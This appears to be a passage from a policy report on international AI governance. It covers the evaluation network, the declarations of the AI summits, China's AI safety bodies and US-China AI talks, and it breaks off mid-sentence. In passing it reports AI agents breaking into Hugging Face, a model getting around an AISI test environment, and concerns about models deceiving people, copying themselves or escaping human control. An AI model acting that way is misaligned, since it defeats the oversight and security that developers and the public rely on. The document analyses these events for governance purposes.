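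The members planned to meet again at the AI summit in New Delhi that month, and in July they met in Seoul, alongside another research conference. The Seoul meeting coincided with the release of their first formal guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. Part of the guide addresses the problem from the first exercise by recommending that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria, but allowing them to give each model different instructions if they want to measure the most it can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities.

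The guide's scope is narrow. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need a specialist, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also leaves out "propensity" tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do and are among the main ways to study loss of control. AISI's April tests of Mythos Preview, in which the model worked as an agent against simulated networks, would fall largely outside the guide's scope, as does the interpretation of results, one of the four priorities of 2024. The members may cover these subjects later. They have said they will pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

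### What governments tell the members to do

This caution exists partly because the members have different jobs at home. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 to help the government with surveys, evaluation methods and standards, and to promote innovation while reducing risks. The institute's June 2024 presentation, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, states that it "is not an R&D organization". It can compare rulebooks, translate tests and organise red-teaming studies, but original research on controlling advanced models is mostly a job for other Japanese bodies. The council of ministries that decides its policy includes defence and the national police, so security had a place in the institute from the beginning, without any change of name.

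South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with a clearer commitment to industry. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said at the opening that it would help Korean AI companies reduce risks that could hold back their "global competitiveness" and would not act as a regulator, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Twenty-four companies, universities and other organisations joined its consortium, including Naver, KT and Kakao. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean companies expand abroad alongside evaluating risks. The institute has a firmer legal position than AISI or CAISI because the AI Basic Act of December 2024 gives it a statutory basis, according to the US International Trade Administration.

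Canada's institute is mainly a research programme within the industry department. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes two streams of work. In one, researchers propose their own projects through CIFAR, a research organisation, and in the other, the National Research Council works on questions chosen by the government. The mandate also includes testing models, but The Logic reported that at the launch in November 2024, officials had not decided whether to seek access to them before release.

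In 2024 Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI Safety Institute. The centre had operated since 2022 on a S$50 million grant to do research and "grow Singapore’s trust technology industry", according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*. It researches testing methods, safe model design and AI-generated content, and provides scientific advice for Singapore's AI governance, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. IMDA, the government's media and communications regulator, partly funds the centre and works with it. Singapore's institute therefore has the closest working tie to a regulator of the five bodies described here, though it issues no rules itself.

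Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine days before the San Diego meeting and shortly before the Network dropped "safety" from its own name. Officials had described the institute to ministers as "a key element of Australia’s regulatory approach to AI" in a submission later released under freedom of information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026). But it has no regulatory powers of its own. It tests models, advises the regulators who apply existing laws, and tries to shape international rules "in Australia's interests". A separate National AI Centre gives businesses guidance on adopting AI, so Australia keeps safety work further apart from support for adoption than Korea or Singapore does. The institute's *About us* page lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence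 agency, among its technical partners.

None of the five institutes can order a company to hand over a model or stop selling one. Each has an economic mandate or belongs to a larger body that has one, which affects how they can cooperate. A Korean official who supports Naver at home has a reason not to share an embarrassing finding about the company with nine other governments, some of which have competitors to promote. Secrecy also complicates cooperation. Australia's institute can work with the country's intelligence agencies, while Singapore's is on a university campus, so a working group that includes both will probably avoid classified material.

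Budgets also limit what the institutes can do. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) puts the Australian budget at A$29.4 million over four years and Canada's at about A$50 million over five. Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year. Britain allocated its institute about A$460 million in a single spending review. Few members besides Britain could afford a large programme of tests on new frontier models, even if developers offered them access. Singapore's leading part in all three exercises is impressive given its budget.

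### Two explanations for the new name

A less flattering reading is that the members dropped "safety" from the network's name to keep the United States in. The United Kingdom and the United States had removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier in 2025, the United States had stopped joining the exercises, and CAISI hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described CAISI's participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", without mentioning safety as a reason. It added that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". No member has said publicly that the name was a concession to the United States, so this remains an inference from timing and tone.

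The other reading is that measurement is the work these ten very different bodies can share. The record before the renaming supports this fairly well. In the first exercise, held under Biden while "safety" was still in the Network's name, the institutes chose school mathematics and explained that they were not trying to produce "safety-oriented results". They also put method first in the third exercise. Japan's institute may not do research and Korea's does not regulate, but both can help establish whether two laboratories would get the same score.

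The second reading better explains the choice of work, and the first probably explains why the members changed the name. The Network had developed measurement methods for a year as a network of safety institutes and could have continued to do so, and the Japanese, Korean, Canadian, Singaporean and Australian bodies all still have "safety" in their titles. The name change has only partly succeeded in keeping the United States engaged. American officials remain active, and the Network's guide builds on a NIST draft, but within ten months of the San Diego meeting the White House was trying to delay the coordinating member's access to American models.

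A focus on measurement can also narrow what the network studies. The guide warns evaluators that automatic grading can push them towards what a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. Similarly, a network that works only on what every member can share will tend to study public benchmarks and released models, because no member's intelligence service or industry ministry objects to those.

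### How far the cooperation goes

Almost everything the Network has produced concerns test methods, the first and least sensitive of the four levels of cooperation. This work is useful because comparing two countries' results reveals little unless the testers have agreed on how to get them, as the nine-point gap in the first exercise shows. Smaller members could hardly have worked this out alone.

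The second level is test results. The Network has published findings on a few models already in use, but has hidden which model did worse. In 2024 its members also planned to share results from their domestic tests "as appropriate", but it is not known whether they do so privately. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada to the Network's 2026 series, proposes going further by having evaluators prepare three versions of their findings. The public would get enough to understand and judge the result, trusted governments would get more sensitive material, and the developer would get the details needed to fix problems. Reports on how to get past a model's safeguards could go securely to the Network's members.

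The proposal is sensible and would give smaller countries warnings they cannot produce themselves. But it would require developers to loosen their confidentiality terms and ten governments to trust one another with instructions for attacking products that most of them use. The timing was also awkward, because although the members had agreed in February that evaluators should be open about their methods and results, the US administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports.

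The Network has not reached the third level, since no member appears to have gained access to an unreleased model through it. The joint tests of Sonnet and o1 came close, but the developers gave each of the two institutes its own access, and neither could pass it on to the other eight members. Australia's institute, a member, has signed its own memorandums with frontier developers, which is probably the realistic route for any member that wants to see a model early. The members have never tried to agree on restraint, the fourth level.

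## What governments would and would not sign at the AI summits

Governments moved towards agreed restraint at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contained none. The joint declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 no longer contained the words "risk" and "safety", and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed it.

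### Four declarations

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None; only risks to "information integrity" | None |
| Security | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Weapons treaties; security throughout a model's life | AI should be "secure"; nothing on national security | "Potential security aspects" need more study |
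| Growth | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" rules | Innovation is one of three linked goals | Innovation, jobs, industrial recovery, digital divides | The main subject: wide adoption and cheaper access |
| Signers | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
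| Britain | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Binding | No | No | No | No |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) attributes the danger from frontier models to deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control". The governments promised to study these risks together, write their own national policies, support a research network and meet again.

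The Seoul summit produced three documents, collected in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration and the statement of intent that led to the Network. The next day, a larger group of ministers signed a more specific text. It said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" who want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers referred to existing weapons treaties for their own states' conduct. None of the four declarations mentions military use of AI.

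Nobody can enforce any of these texts. Even the Seoul deadline was only an "ambition", and the governments that missed it faced no consequence.

### The Paris refusals

The Paris statement was weak on risk before anyone refused to sign it. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft dated 30 January 2025 that already lacked the Seoul thresholds, and the final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is almost identical. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The signers praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, then turned to other subjects. They announced a platform for public-interest AI and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and jobs, and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

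On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, argued that restricting AI now would protect the companies already in the lead and could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, saying that small firms have to choose between "endless legal compliance costs" and the risk of huge fines, and that some block European users instead. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and international rules that help the industry grow.

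Vance also made a security argument, warning against deals with "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence and surveillance, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). He was rejecting a statement that China was about to sign.

Vance's point about small firms has some merit against a law like the GDPR, but almost none against the Paris statement, which placed no duties on any company and listed avoiding "market concentration" among its priorities. His speech may not explain the refusal to sign, since the United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Press reports at the time mentioned American concerns about the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", both in the statement's title. The United States probably disliked the UN plans as well.

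Britain, by contrast, complained that the statement did too little. Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. A Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "this isn't about the US".

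Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). But Britain was complaining about what the statement left out. It does not mention national security, and on governance it offers a "global reflection" instead of a plan. Three days later Kyle renamed the British institute, which is consistent with the government wanting more said about security. The British explanation was therefore believable in February 2025, but it became harder to believe a year later.

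### New Delhi and the American signature

Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the New Delhi summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", though participants still discussed safety. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is mostly about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, training and wider adoption. Its short section on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". India's government said it released the text a day late to collect more signatures (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). Fortune (2026) initially counted 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, and the ministry's list later grew to 92. The delay did not change the wording, which closely matches a draft of 10 February (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*,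 2026).

The United States signed that declaration at the same summit where Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He criticised the UN's dialogue on AI governance for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The United States and India also issued a separate declaration in favour of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

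These positions are compatible because the New Delhi text requires so little of its signatories. It omits the Paris statement's references to the UN dialogue, human rights and gender equality, and includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

Britain also signed the New Delhi text, although the text has no clearer plan for global governance than the Paris statement did and hardly addresses the "harder questions" about national security. If such gaps justified a refusal in 2025, they should have justified another in 2026. The American position, however, had changed. Before the Paris summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, had told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the United States did. Britain's stated reason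 for refusing in Paris therefore looks incomplete, though Downing Street's denial may still be true, because Britain may also have been reluctant to refuse twice in a row or to offend India.

In New Delhi, Kratsios told governments that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology instead of trying to build everything at home. He promoted American infrastructure on the terms "They build it; it's yours." The package included finance for developing countries that import American AI, a program to fit foreign companies' products into American systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help with installation.

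Four months later Lutnick's export order cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Models downloaded to a country's own data centres would have kept running, so part of the offer still stands. But Kratsios boasted that more than three-quarters of the billion people on America's leading AI platforms live abroad. Most of them presumably use models hosted by American companies, and Washington has shown it can cut off that access.

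### What the declarations have produced

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific account of AI's capabilities and risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* provides one. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. AISI helps to run the report's secretariat. The writers have full control of the content and make no policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support it more easily.

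The list of countries that nominated members of the advisory panel includes China but not the United States. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the American government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It had supported the first edition, in January 2025, and the Department of Commerce did not explain the change. The lack of American backing did little scientific harm, because researchers at American universities helped write the report and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among its reviewers. It may matter more politically, since the government with the most influence over frontier developers has not accepted the shared evidence.

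In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Kyle had similarly narrowed AISI's mandate, but the stated reason for narrowing the report was to avoid duplicating the UN's scientific panel. The change left the report more room to cover severe risks while the summit texts were dropping them.

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords. In it he highlights "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer takes set precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. The same month, his government published a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". A foreword commits a government to even less than a declaration does, and it does not need the agreement of 90 countries.

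Companies have done more than governments to carry out the Seoul promises. At the summit, a group of developers agreed to write safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The summit deserves some of the credit, but the EU's Code of Practice, published that year, also commits its signers to writing this kind of document. Companies still choose their own limits. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements, so voluntary promises can at least give lawmakers a starting point.

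Ministers in Seoul planned a shared definition of severe risk, but governments have set thresholds separately. The EU's AI Act has a public one based on computing power, and the United States has a classified one for hacking ability.

### The proposals of November 2026

After the summer's agent break-outs, several leaders tried again to reach an agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

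The alerts may be the most useful part. With a working alert system, at least the French government could have learned sooner about July's break-in at Hugging Face. But the system would not cover an incident at Google or Meta.

Ten days later, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He acknowledged more danger than Vance or Kratsios had in their summit speeches. His position fits the administration's policy at home, where it tests models under a voluntary framework and has persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors. The administration accepts checks that it controls or that companies have volunteered for, but not rules that another government could enforce against those companies.

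UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for much more on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN already has a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, which presented its first report in the summer of 2026 and warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The United States sent a White House adviser to the meeting where the panel presented its report, and the adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth (Brookings). Given that limited participation, the United States is unlikely to accept UN oversight of its companies a year later.

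Burnham's proposal, the Manchester Compact, may have better prospects. Announcing it on 30 November, the Prime Minister called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office listed its four subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, both absent from the Paris Call, but it normally works by consensus, so either could block a text.

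Burnham could probably win American support for a compact that describes what American companies already do, such as hiring auditors. Such a compact would have some value if Chinese developers joined. To go further, Britain would have to persuade Trump to accept the kind of international duty he had rejected eleven days earlier. Britain also has no frontier AI law of its own to point to yet.

### Why the texts became weaker

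CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that governments came to see AI more as an economic asset to win than as a hazard to contain. Analysts quoted by Arab News give more weight to the breadth of New Delhi's agenda and the vagueness of earlier promises. The growing number of signers could also have weakened the texts, since it is harder for 90 countries to agree than for 28.

The Seoul summit is evidence against the theory that broader agendas and more signatories dilute agreements on AI safety. Its organisers had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, yet the text on severe risks became more precise. The statement signed by ministers from 27 countries was also more specific than the one signed by the leaders of ten.

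Paris fits the theory better. The number of countries doubled, and much of the new material concerned development and digital divides, which matter more to many of the newcomers than frontier risks do. But 21 of the 27 countries that had promised to work on thresholds in Seoul also signed in Paris. They could have put the thresholds in a separate document, as the Seoul signers had done with their statement on safety science. France, as host, apparently did not want this. It may have been protecting its AI industry, and the statement lists "industrial recovery" among its priorities. Or, judging by Bouverot's remark, the organisers may simply not have believed in the risks. American pressure is an unlikely cause, because the French draft was full of language the Trump administration disliked.

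American objections are a better explanation for why "safety" disappeared in New Delhi than the number of governments involved. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title, so the word was acceptable to nearly every government. Kratsios's remarks about policies made "in the name of safety" point to American objections, as does how much else in the text suited Washington. This is still an inference, because the draft of 10 February was a revised version and no public record shows who asked for which changes.

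Economic interests therefore explain more of the weakening than security interests do, while the larger membership mainly explains why development took up so much of the later texts. Britain even gave national security as its reason for wanting a stronger statement in Paris. The Paris Call is further evidence that a small group does not guarantee firm promises. Only six countries had to agree on it, but ten companies also had to agree, and some of them would have had to submit their own models to the tests.

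## China's AI safety bodies and the talks between Beijing and Washington

China signed three of the four summit declarations, but it has never joined the network of AI safety bodies that grew out of the Seoul meeting. At first it was unclear who could have represented China in the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of universities and laboratories, emerged as the answer only days before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Since then Chinese officials have written more openly about losing control of AI. In September 2026 Beijing and Washington agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, though they have not said publicly what counts as one.

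### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the word for seat belt and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Britain caused much argument in English when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the two names are usually translated the same way in Chinese.

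A translator has to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, sometimes differently from one sentence to the next. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), asks developers to build more *anquan* into AI agents, where the word clearly means safety. The next sentence opposes governments that stretch the idea of national *anquan* and put their own *anquan* above that of others, where it clearly means security. Other uses are harder to translate. Wang (2026), in *准确把握人工智能的发展逻辑与治理路径*, a newspaper article on AI governance, quotes President Xi Jinping's demand that AI be "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". Here the word could mean that AI should not hurt its users, that hackers should not be able to break into it, or that it should not threaten the state, and Xi probably means all three.

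The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, matters most in documents that give officials a task. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the country's AI safety frameworks, also censors the internet, so *anquan* in its rules often includes keeping politically unwelcome answers out of chatbots. Since 2023 developers have had to pass an *anquan* assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. China therefore already has a compulsory check before release, which Britain and the United States lack, but it mainly covers content. Chinese officials could add tests for loss of control without changing the check's name or legal basis, and foreigners would find it hard to tell from the documents whether they had.

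### A coalition in place of an institute

The association's English name puts safety before development. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that the Chinese name reverses the order and ends with "network" rather than "association". A literal translation would be "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Members can truthfully tell foreign safety institutes that they are a counterpart and tell ministries at home that development comes first.

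Tsinghua University in Beijing is the association's hub and provides its address, phone number and many of its leading staff. Other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT already test AI systems for risks.

AI Frontiers attributes the coalition design to political pragmatism. Several parts of the Chinese state could claim responsibility for AI safety, including the CAC, which writes many of the rules, the industry ministry, which has CAICT's testers, and the foreign ministry, which handles the diplomacy. Creating a single institute would have meant choosing among them. The initiative also seems to have come partly from below. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association's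 emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home and tension abroad.

The association appears to have no power to demand an unreleased model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other developer. AISI and CAISI also lack that power, but each has a minister who can call a company on its behalf. As a coalition, the association would first have to find a minister to do this.

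The association's output seems to be mostly meetings and statements, while its members do the technical work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models for hacking skill, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and other dangers, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, though the laboratory could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Those models are long out of date. The list of dangers is more informative than the results because it is close to what Britain's institute set out to test in 2023.

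### Official warnings about loss of control

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the official warnings to September 2024. A later framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). On 3 November 2026, the state's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an online essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance").

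| Date | Text | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework under the CAC's guidance | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | Adds a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour; users should keep the final decision |
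| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| By early October 2026 | Newer framework | Warns of a "self-accelerating trend" |
| November 2026 | Planning agency's announcement | Promises faster legislation and life-cycle safety standards |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints |

Qing Yuan's essay goes further than the frameworks. It describes the escape of frontier models as already under way, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter piece, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called the passage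 the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

It is less clear how much an essay in *Qiushi* guides policy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" in which real events, party ideology, a "world of ideas" (scholars, think tanks and journalists) and finally the bureaucracy shape a rule. A *Qiushi* essay belongs near the top of that funnel. It shows officials what they may safely say and perhaps what they should work on, but it does not bind developers.

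Judging by the record since 2024, AI safety ideas in China do seem to move from discussion toward policy. By May 2026, a speculative scenario in a framework had become a set of practical expectations for makers of AI agents. However, these expectations concern products in use. China does not seem to have limited how powerful a model its companies may train or stopped them from publishing weights, and either step would be a greater sacrifice.

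Collections of quotations can exaggerate the trend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, assembled one in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It includes a warning about human extinction that Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the UN Security Council. Zeng's concern is no doubt sincere, but the institute was looking for encouraging statements, and other Chinese statements describe different dangers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the State Security Minister, also called for much stronger AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, because American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Both warnings are about *anquan*, but the first would justify spending on research into controlling AI, and the second on defence against American hackers.

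Zhong Yan's article shows a third use of AI safety, as grounds for criticizing the United States. It appeared days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it presents the break-in as proof that a market-led country pays too little attention to safety. Chinese readers could have drawn a similar lesson from a Chinese model three weeks later, in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at AISI.

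### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks in California six months earlier. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Neither government announced a second round before Biden left office.

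On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so the commitment required little of either, and it included no means of verification. It was still the first limit on AI that the two leaders had agreed on.

Under Trump, the two governments resumed discussing AI as part of their trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, and Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes trade and AI together. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the AI discussion within "consultations on economic and trade issues". This gives AI a regular place on the agenda and negotiators whom both leaders trust. But these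 negotiators also bargain over tariffs and soybeans, and they treat a safety measure as one more thing that either side can offer or withhold.

Xi visited Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published afterwards. Both announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the English text China's State Council released the next day uses "AI Dialogue" throughout. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it is a poor start for two governments that will have to agree on what "serious incident" means.

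*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the two sides jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications, and concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

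Bessent has since given the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let them alert each other directly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

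The summer's two escapes show how much remains undecided. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had no special connection to China. Washington might have considered it a matter for the police and the two companies, but Beijing would surely have wanted to know that an unreleased American model could do this. British testers found the problem with Kimi K3, so the Chinese government may have known less about its own country's model than AISI did. A channel between two governments helps only if companies and testers report incidents to them promptly. Thorbecke therefore also wants direct channels between companies and researchers.

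Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," Trump told NBC, but added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement in a television interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it meant that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

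Only the first version would cover an air-defence system that fires on an incoming missile faster than a person can react. The second would also leave out most individual drone strikes. Both go further than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", because a commander who approves a list of targets that a machine drew up in seconds would count as involved.

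Bessent had expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing practices, but neither AsiaOne nor BigGo Finance mentions one at Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Chips and suspicion

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remains the best that China can buy under licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind".

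Qing Yuan's essay, published the same day, is the most official statement of the Chinese complaint. It says that "certain countries" have treated AI as a security matter in every respect, imposed repeated rounds of export controls, and formed small clubs outside the United Nations. The resulting distrust has made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The Chinese term for the first charge, *fan anquanhua*, is close to what Western scholars mean by excessive securitisation. The charge is odd coming from a party whose own minister of state security had warned about American models two months earlier.

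The complaint still has some basis. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. If that is the aim, a Chinese official has reason to ask whether any American safety proposal is meant to keep China behind. Chinese suspicion extends to private companies, and a state newspaper dismissed Anthropic's call for slower AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Americans are also distrustful, and accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which Beijing denies.

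Chip controls have not prevented talks. The two governments agreed on the alert channel after years of such controls, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the newest ones. But the controls seem to limit what the two sides will discuss. Each side can accept a warning line to a rival, but joint risk assessment would mean showing that rival how quickly its own AI is advancing.

The controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which are one of the few promising things to monitor because inspectors can count them. As long as China depends on American designs, Washington has sales records and some influence over what the chips can report about their use. It would lose both if Chinese companies replaced those designs with their own. Supporters of the controls can answer that dependence on American chips gives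 Beijing a reason to negotiate at all, though Chinese buyers' lack of interest in the H200 suggests that this reason is weakening.

### Safety research that rivals could share

Bucknall and co-authors look at the problem from the technical side in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Cooperation on "AI safety" is too broad a thing to be for or against, since some kinds of research reveal far more than others. They name four risks of working with a rival:

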